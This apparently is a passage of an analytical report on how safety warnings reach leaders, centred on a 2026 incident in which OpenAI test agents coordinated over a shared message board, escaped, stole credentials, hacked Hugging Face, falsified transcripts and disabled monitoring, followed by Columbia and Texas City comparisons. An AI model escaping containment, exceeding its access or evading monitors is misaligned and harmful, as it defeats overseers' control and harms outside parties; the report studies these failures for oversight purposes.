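The on-call staff who respond to security alerts had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the security incident. The leaders responsible for responding to security incidents apparently did not have this information, even though it didn't have to travel from researchers to the security team.

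In the inequality D + L + A ≤ W, the time available (W) was 60 days and detection (D) took 14. That left 46 days for the information to reach a decision-maker (L) and for that person to act (A). In July, OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of an alert, so acting needn't have taken long. Even a memo that took a month to reach the right person would have arrived in time. The staff had plenty of time, unlike the testers who got only days to assess OpenAI's models in 2025, but the information hardly moved toward a decision-maker.

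An earlier warning might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI repaired the shared service in July, and the agents found another way out within days. But leaders who knew about the message board would have had reason to ask why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, as well as how they had got out. They might then have kept the tests off until someone could watch them.

### The alert of 27 June

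OpenAI hasn't explained why its on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This makes the decision hard to judge fairly.

The staff may have had a sensible reason. ExploitGym requires models to hack, so suspicious activity during a run is roughly what a security engineer would expect to see. The staff also did the first part of the job well by tracing the activity to its source and correctly describing what the agents were using the service for. If tests of this kind often set off alarms, stopping every test that did so would make testing impossible.

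Still, they had found agents using a message board in a test that was supposed to keep them apart. The agents had also created administrator accounts for themselves in the shared service the day before, but responders reported finding an unauthorised account there only on 5 July. A longer investigation in June might have found the same evidence eight days sooner.

A machine produced this alert on time, and staff investigated it and understood at least part of what it meant. On the available evidence, other considerations outweighed it, though OpenAI hasn't said what they were. The on-call staff "advised", so presumably someone else could have overruled them, and it isn't clear whether that person heard about the message board. If the advice reached that person without that detail, filtering also played a part.

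The episode casts some doubt on the idea that a measured safety problem reaches decision-makers as fast as a measured commercial one. Anthropic immediately reversed a change to Claude Code when its tests showed a 3% drop in quality. OpenAI's alert was also concrete information, but the test continued. One difference is that a 3% drop in quality is easy to interpret, whereas an alert about scanning shows that something happened but not how much it matters. A measurement may not get a response unless the company has agreed on a level at which somebody has to act.

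OpenAI acknowledges that behaviour like this doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer checking for an intruder will be relieved to hear that the activity comes from the company's own test, but a researcher who studies whether models follow their instructions might find that alarming. Similarly, OpenAI seems to have treated testers' doubts about GPT-4o as a comment on tone.

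Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. The break-in began 14 days after the June alert.

### Did the outage get a faster response because it stopped a service?

The shared service stopped working late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours later. They also removed credentials the agents had been using and reported a flaw to the software's vendor.

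The outage plausibly got a faster response because it stopped a service. An outage interrupts people's work, so they complain, and it clearly needs fixing. Someone who receives an alert about odd behaviour first has to decide whether it is a problem.

The evidence was also stronger in July, because responders had found that agents controlled the service. But some of that evidence had existed since 26 June. The outage seems to have helped mainly by forcing people to look inside the service to repair it.

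The response to the 19 July alert suggests that staff could act quickly without an outage. OpenAI mentions no service failure that day, yet staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. They had already dealt with one serious compromise that month, so they had more reason to be suspicious. Three alerts are too few to separate the effect of an outage from those of stronger evidence and recent experience.

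The outage may also have led OpenAI to focus too narrowly on restoring service, which it did quickly. Staff closed the route that the agents had used to gain control, and tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

This comparison is consistent with the claim that a problem gets attention more easily when it interrupts work. It doesn't support the stronger claim that OpenAI put commercial news first, because an outage in a research system isn't a commercial signal and OpenAI says its products kept working.

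### The eight days when nobody noticed

The fault from 11 to 19 July was slow detection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Rarity had helped to hide Anthropic's faults in 2025, but it can't explain this delay, because the board had more than a thousand messages within hours of the first one.

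Many agents also described what they were doing in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One agent that refused to take part called the attack "clearly infrastructure hacking". OpenAI had programs that checked this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, they covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they weren't running on these evaluations.

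OpenAI could have calculated other numbers earlier. In a review after the incident, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The list of unsolved tasks turned out to be a good guide to where the misbehaviour would start, as well as information about the models' ability, but this connection was recognised only in the later investigation.

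At least two people e-mailed top executives months before the break-in to ask for better monitoring, The New York Times reported. The executives prioritized the release schedule in their reply, and the company added no security measures, according to the part of the story reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The e-mails may have been about different tests. If they concerned tests like ExploitGym, executives had rejected a warning about monitoring, and the lack of monitoring then prevented the company from noticing the break-in.

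The people who replied had the authority to change things. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes these details and OpenAI's response that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns.

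### The escalation rules of August 2026

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who can then end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

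The second half hour is the more important change. Under the new rule, someone needs a good reason to let a test continue, rather than to stop it as in June, so staff who are unsure should pause. An on-call engineer also no longer has to prove that a strange result is dangerous, which few people could do in the middle of the night.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 (UTC), and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents stole internal credentials, starting at 14:43 according to OpenAI's timeline, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A response within an hour would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the first theft, provided that the monitor had rated the alert as severe and staff had been able to stop the tests at once. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to halt evaluations across the whole company.

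OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, a one-hour response would easily have been fast enough. But the estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI studied this incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and it may have used the improved monitors for the estimate. They would detect this break-in more easily than one nobody had anticipated.

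Monitors can also fail. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

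The deadlines apply to alerts from monitors, and OpenAI's report sets no time limit for passing on an employee's observation. The longest delay in this case began with such an observation, when a team saw something odd in late May. The planned rules do list unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for escalation, so a team that saw a message board would have a category to report it under.

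OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. The rule on restarts might have mattered most in July. The company hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether that person asked if anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

### The pause in training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was narrower than the word implies. But OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company says the work caused significant costs and delays to its research. This is good evidence that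 safety information can override commercial goals once it reaches decision-makers.

It's not entirely clear what prompted OpenAI's new safeguards. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also rated an unreleased model called Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own safety framework committed it to pausing development. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in.

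Unlike the June alert, the Astra rating came from a formal assessment, and OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to such a result. Nobody had written a rule for what to do if agents started leaving one another notes. The comparison is imperfect because the break-in came before the pause and had made executives much more willing to accept delays. OpenAI might have kept its commitment without the break-in, but this case can't show whether it would have.

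### What METR could and couldn't check

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

METR's report is strongest on what the agents did and why. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI says they were searching for solutions. METR's researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

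METR's report reveals little about how information moved inside OpenAI. The company set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The observation in May came before that period, and although the June alert fell within it, METR didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. METR also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so it couldn't confirm that report's claims.

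OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack. Those limits leave OpenAI's own account of who knew what largely unchecked.

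Some of the people who could add to that account have left OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by October the company had fired safety staff who were involved in the investigation. Three former employees answered allegations about their dismissals in a public letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, new deadlines for monitors won't address the possibility that the remaining staff are now more cautious about raising concerns.

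### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's own dates show that it ignored some of these signs and missed others.

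According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, however, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Both accounts are partly true, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July but OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack at least three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

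California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening doesn't include the number of these incidents that came before the June alert. If many did, the on-call staff may have seen the activity as routine. That would help explain their advice, but it would also make the company's wider situation more worrying.

California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem and would keep working constructively with the attorney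 general's office.

California still has to prove the allegations in its complaint. State lawyers say OpenAI has answered their subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the case goes ahead, they may obtain internal records. The on-call notes from 27 June would be especially useful, because they might show what the staff knew, whom they told and why they advised letting the test run.

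## The Columbia accident of 2003

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had 13 members, a staff of more than 120 and nearly seven months, whereas METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for their evidence. The board's investigators examined over 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). They also obtained meeting transcripts, personal notes and an e-mail that an engineer wrote but never sent. They could therefore follow both a schedule and a safety concern through the same organisation, often hour by hour.

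NASA's funding depended on its schedule rather than on sales, so this section treats news about the schedule as the equivalent of commercial news.

### The strike

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. The foam made a hole in a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material. The crew spent 16 days in orbit. When they re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven crew members.

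The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that photo analysts saw the foam strike on film at 9:30 the next morning. That same afternoon, a manager phoned Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program, and Linda Ham, who chaired the flight's mission management team. But no camera had a clear view of the impact, in one case because of a badly maintained lens, so nobody knew how much damage the foam had done.

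### The countdown to Node 2

In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The most important date in that plan became 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to carry up Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station.

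NASA constantly reminded managers of the Node 2 launch date. Every month the heads of the shuttle and station programs briefed NASA's administrator, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days of margin left before the launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Employees found the screensaver amusing because they didn't believe NASA could make the date, but it made clear to them what headquarters wanted.

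Days of margin are very hard information, and anyone can see whether the number has gone up or down. Workers told the board that people who found an extra day were praised, while nobody wanted to be the one to say that the date was impossible. By December 2002 the margin was gone. Program managers estimated that Node 2 would fly one to two months late, but they kept the target date.

Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, and investigators thought the weight of the evidence was on the workers' side.

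### How NASA treated an earlier foam strike

On 7 October 2002 a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and hit one of its booster rockets. NASA had classified every known earlier loss of foam from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The photo analysts recommended the same classification this time. Instead, at a meeting that Dittemore chaired and Ham attended, NASA assigned the tank's engineers an "action", with a report due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch in November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA had two flights scheduled before the report was due.

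The board concluded that the Node 2 date appeared to have influenced this decision, but that is an inference, and NASA had another reason to hurry. A delay past early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond a 180-day limit that NASA had agreed with its flight surgeons and others. Managers had also grown used to foam strikes, since debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and every damaged shuttle had landed.

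Before the November launch, managers received an estimate from NASA's headquarters safety office that there was a 99% probability foam would not come off the same place again. Investigators later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten, so the office had understated the risk roughly tenfold. Anyone who saw only the 99% figure could not have known that the calculation left out three earlier losses by starting the count after them, and that it gave equal weight to the right side of the tank, where nobody had ever seen foam come off.

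On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, Ham reread the case for flying with the foam problem and e-mailed Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". By then most of her questions about the foam concerned the next mission, in which she also had a senior role. If the case were rejected, that launch would be delayed, and Node 2 might be too. Managers arranged for photographs of Columbia's left wing to be rushed to Houston for analysis, but only after its planned landing.

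The foam strike had implications for both safety and the schedule, and the people in charge quickly understood how it could affect the schedule.

### Three requests for a picture

The American military had telescopes and satellites that might have photographed Columbia's wing in orbit. NASA's engineers and contractors asked for such images three times.

| Date | Who asked | Who received the request | What happened next |
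|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale asked the military to start planning on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked a Defense Department office what it would take |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, joint leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department | Shack replied the next day that the program wasn't asking for outside help |

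On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Ham what he and Hale had started. According to the board's reconstruction, Ham spent the next hour or so asking several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. At 8:30, within 90 minutes of Hale's request, a NASA liaison officer cancelled the military's work.

Ham has said publicly that she didn't know the damage team wanted pictures. This is plausible, because White had spoken to Austin informally on behalf of worried employees, and Rocha had sent his e-mail through the engineering department, outside the mission's chain of command. But Ham did know that somebody had asked for images, and she never asked the damage team whether it wanted them. The team also made a mistake. It took the cancellation as a final answer to Rocha's request, when the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's.

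All three requests came from people with a good reason to want pictures, but only the first came early enough to be much use. After the accident, NASA worked out that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready to launch on 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew ran out of the canisters that cleaned their air. To attempt this rescue, managers would have needed proof of severe damage before 22 January. In the inequality D + L + A ≤ W, W was therefore about six days. The photo analysts took one day (D), and Page made his request that same day. Hale did not act on it until five days later, which used up the rest of the time.

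NASA's rules required the mission management team to meet every day, but it held only five meetings during the flight. It didn't meet between 17 and 21 January, a period that included a weekend and a public holiday.

### Eight missed opportunities

The board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. On 19 January Rocha e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but never got an answer. Nobody asked the astronaut David Brown for the rest of the video he had shot of the fuel tank. On 22 January a safety manager at headquarters, Michael Card, raised the idea of military images with two safety officials. One said he had heard that the strike was within NASA's experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers.

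A week later Card discussed an offer of help from the military with William Readdy, the head of space flight. The mission team had already concluded that the strike was harmless, so Readdy accepted the offer only as a low priority that wouldn't interfere with other work, and the military took no pictures.

The total of eight includes Hale's call to the military, which came from the first request for images. Several of the others also trace back to the same few worried people, so these weren't eight independent warnings. But they show that the concern reached many parts of NASA, including its safety office, without reaching anyone who would insist on an answer.

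### From forty minutes to three

The damage team's main tool was a program called Crater, which estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested it on objects of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The Boeing engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this prediction because the program had overestimated the damage from small objects and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile.

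On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The briefing was shortened to fit the schedule but still took 40 minutes, and an hour later McCormack covered the subject with Ham's team in about three minutes, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its report.

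McCormack did tell the meeting that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but he showed none of the team's charts, and nobody asked a technical question. Ham repeated the conclusion that there was no risk to the flight, and the official minutes didn't mention the strike at all. Even the engineers had put their main caveat, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data, at the bottom of a slide whose title suggested that the analysis was cautious.

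No one was obviously to blame for this filtering. Each person passed on the short conclusion but dropped some of the longer reasons to doubt it. A manager who received only the conclusion would have thought it much more certain than the engineers did.

### Informal advice and official channels

Reassurance reached the shuttle's managers more easily. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close ties to them, didn't need a "requirement" to give his view. He told several of them that any damage would only need repair after landing. He was an expert on tiles but not on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the foam had hit. The managers didn't ask about the limits of his expertise or seek another opinion.

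By contrast, the request for pictures failed largely over procedure. The board found that managers asked who wanted the images instead of whether the images were worth having. They seemed more concerned about staff using the proper channels than about the analysis, even though they were taking informal advice themselves. The day after the cancellation, a NASA liaison asked the military to help ensure that future requests came through official channels.

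The Columbia Accident Investigation Board named this "informal chain of command" among the organisational causes of the accident. Informal contact isn't harmful in itself. The Argentine bank's loan officers seemed to keep more influence when they worked in the same building as the person approving the loan. At NASA, however, the person with easy access to managers agreed with them, while the engineers who disagreed had to use the formal route.

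### Having to prove that it was unsafe

A United Space Alliance manager told the damage team that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but couldn't point to a rule that required images. Managers also wanted evidence that the damage was dangerous before they would allow imaging, and the team couldn't provide that evidence without images.

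NASA normally required people to prove that a situation was safe. The board found that managers had reversed this, so engineers had to prove it was unsafe. A lack of information then became a reason to carry on rather than to stop and investigate. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position on 27 June 2026, and the company's August rule on pausing tests puts the burden back on proving safety, as NASA had intended.

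Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. Other team members said they feared ridicule, which fits the research on silence at work.

### Challenger and structural secrecy

NASA had already lost one shuttle, Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. As with Columbia, engineers had seen problems with the part on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept them. The presidential commission that investigated criticised NASA for making a contractor show that a launch would be dangerous instead of requiring it to show that the launch was safe. It also blamed pressure from a rising number of flights.

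The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The board borrowed her term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept events that their own rules forbid. Her idea of structural secrecy is more useful for studying how information moves. Vaughan argued that an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing or understanding something even when nobody is hiding it. Specialists can't easily judge one another's work, and each level of management receives a shorter version of what the level below it knew.

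When Ham looked for a "requirement" for the pictures, for example, she asked several people directly, and as far as anyone knows they answered honestly. But because of how the mission was structured, the engineers who wanted the pictures were not among the people she asked.

The Challenger commission thought the people who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Columbia's managers, by contrast, knew about the foam strike within a day, and their e-mails show they knew a large enough piece of foam could destroy a shuttle. They lacked a measurement of this strike and had turned down the chance to get one.

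### Was the danger clear at the time?

The account above is easy to follow because readers now know which of the mission's problems mattered. At Ham's meeting on 21 January, her team dealt with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and excess weight before it reached the foam. The engineers didn't foresee the disaster either. They formally concluded that the strike posed no danger to the flight, and on 26 January Rocha himself reported the same about the last case they had studied. Engineers who kept worrying after that were thinking about flat tires on landing and hadn't considered that the shuttle might break up.

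This is a strong defence against the charge that managers should have known about the hole, but a much weaker defence of their refusal to look. Whether to look was the decision they faced, and we can judge it using only what they knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

NASA relied heavily on past success. Before Columbia's last flight, it knew of four occasions when large pieces of foam had come off the same part of the tank, and all four shuttles had landed safely. Even if one such loss in five were fatal, four in a row would end safely about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the record couldn't rule out a very high risk.

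NASA had also handled a similar case differently in 1988, when debris hit Atlantis and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis turned out to have lost a tile, and its commander thought hot gas might have burned through without the thick metal plate underneath. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, which made outside images more valuable.

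Managers believed some of the possible objections to taking pictures, which were that they would be expensive, blurred or useless. But the board found no evidence that anyone had asked what the images would cost or how good they would be. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's equipment could do. According to personal notes obtained by investigators, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She may have been right, since a rescue would have needed almost perfect preparation and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. But NASA studied whether a rescue was possible only after the accident, and then judged it challenging but feasible.

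### An authority outside the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent technical authority take responsibility for the shuttle's technical requirements, including any decision to waive one. It argued that whoever decides on waivers shouldn't also have to think about cost and schedule, as program managers do. The existing safety staff weren't independent. The shuttle program paid for their services, and they attended the meetings about the foam without challenging anyone.

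One model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Those rockets had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Military and commercial launches differ in many other ways, so the checks may explain only part of that gap.

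NASA had received similar advice after Challenger, when the presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986 without that authority, and its safety staff continued to depend on other programs for money. Government auditors concluded in 1990 that the agency still had no independent and effective safety organisation. An AI company could easily do the same by appointing a head of safety whose budget and staff depend on the people launching the product.

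NASA set up a technical authority after Columbia, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the authority worked. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights, and at that rate, 22 safe flights in a row would have had about a two-in-three chance even without any improvement.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the July launch of Discovery because they were worried about foam. The head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, had held the same job in 2003 and deferred to the shuttle's managers. This time he put his objection on record, and it reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, before the launch. Griffin overruled both men, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

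## The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005

Columbia's managers never had a measurement of the damage to the shuttle's wing, but they might not have listened to their engineers even with one. BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, kept plenty of safety figures, and BP's executives paid most attention to the injury rate, which was improving in the months before an explosion killed 15 people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report as *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The agency modelled its investigation on the Columbia board's, so it looked at BP's organisation as well as its equipment. On the agency's recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel studied all five of BP's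 American refineries and interviewed more than 700 people, but it had no direct contact with BP's board of directors. It judged the board mainly from reports, extracts from minutes and interviews with managers.

### The overfilled tower

On the morning of 23 March 2005, workers restarted a unit that processes ingredients for gasoline. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Managers had known for at least 13 days that the level gauge needed repair but had postponed the repair until after the restart.

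The tower overflowed into a drum whose stack opened to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m. An idling truck probably ignited it. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. Another 180 people were injured, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

In more than three-quarters of the tower's restarts over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could measure. The refinery's computers had recorded this, but operators didn't report the deviations and managers didn't review the records.

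### Why the injury rate looked good

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. Personal safety covers hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. BP measured safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The official US version of this rate excludes deaths.

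In May 2004 a contractor at Texas City died in a fall. Two months later, managers there told the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site's injury rate was the "best ever". In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers.

A refinery's injury rate can fall while the refinery becomes more dangerous. In a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers, 20 are injured in a year, a rate of 1 per 100. A safety campaign cuts injuries to 15, lowering the rate by a quarter. Meanwhile, neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, but there is a 96% chance that no explosion occurs that year and managers see only the lower injury rate.

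After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP told the British regulator that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security". In 2004 three BP engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, published an article making a similar point. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a number of BP managers, including top executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

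Companies commonly relied on injury rates, as BP did. American law required them to record injuries, which made the figures easy to compare, while the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. It visited Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, but didn't identify the likelihood of a catastrophe.

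### The figures that counted

Texas City did measure process safety. The figures in this table come from the two investigations.

| Figure for Texas City | Before the explosion | Did it affect pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 | Yes |
| Profit | Over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery | Yes, through managers' financial targets |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | No |
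| Overdue equipment inspections | 1,641 at the end of 2003, 1,788 a year later | No |
| Process safety tasks completed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Only until 2003 |

Half of the site's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the bonus formula. The process safety manager said that the completion of safety tasks had declined since BP removed that measure from the formula. Budget pressure may also have contributed, but the timing suggests that staff prioritized work that counted toward the bonus.

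In 2003, BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections. Their annual report to the committee the next year included neither. The Baker Panel also found that managers combined the refineries' figures as they reported them up the hierarchy, which made a bad trend at one site hard for senior executives to see.

The refining and marketing division's report to BP's chief executive for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety but did not mention Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths that year. The board's committee did receive general accounts of process safety problems, including three years of reports that staff weren't following BP's safety rules. The directors therefore had reason to ask questions, but they lacked the local figures needed to know which refinery to ask about.

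So measuring a safety problem didn't ensure that BP's leaders would pay attention to it. The counts of leaks and overdue inspections were as concrete as any sales figure, but BP hadn't regularly included them in the reports and contracts its leaders used.

### How far the warnings travelled

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study reports "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | Executives in London | In October, BP's head of refining says the business is in financial "crisis mode" |
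| September 2003 | An audit finds the refinery's equipment in poor condition | Auditors in London, who review it with 34 other audits | BP orders checks on its basic safety rules, which mostly concern personal safety |
| September 2004 | A presentation classes Texas City as high risk | BP's refining leaders | The site adds the completion of process safety tasks to its goals in early 2005 |
| January 2005 | A survey finds an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site leaders, then two refining vice presidents in February | Site leaders accept the findings |
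| 15 March 2005 | The site's safety plan says the refinery will probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Site managers | The explosion, eight days later |

Four of these five warnings reached people outside the site with power over budgets or safety policy. Some contained figures, such as the 2002 study, which counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. The survey was less concrete, but it covered 1,080 employees, and its consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the equipment.

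BP's vice president for refining safety later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that relying on the wrong measure did harm. The executives had heard about the danger, but they took an accurate figure about a different hazard as a sign that the site was recovering.

The same thing happened at the refinery itself. On 17 March 2005, its leader summarised the survey's findings for supervisors and told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

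### Reporting bad news

After a burst pipe caused a $30 million fire in March 2004, BP's investigators wrote that "bad news is not encouraged" and that incentives might lead people to hide mistakes. According to the March 2005 safety plan, staff weren't reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". If they kept quiet about injuries as well as equipment problems, their fear would have lowered the reported injury rate while also hiding process hazards.

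Staff who did report incidents sometimes put them in the wrong category. The drum and stack involved in the explosion had eight earlier incidents. Three never entered any BP database, and staff recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The category mattered, as it did with OpenAI's testers and on-call staff, because a reader of an environmental report wants to know how much gas escaped and may not ask what would have happened if it had caught fire.

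The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blamed the lack of a useful response to reports. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the tasks from its process safety investigations. Workers described dangerous conditions that continued after they had told managers about them, because "the unit cannot come down now". They could reasonably have concluded that another report would be a waste of time.

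### Costs and an open stack

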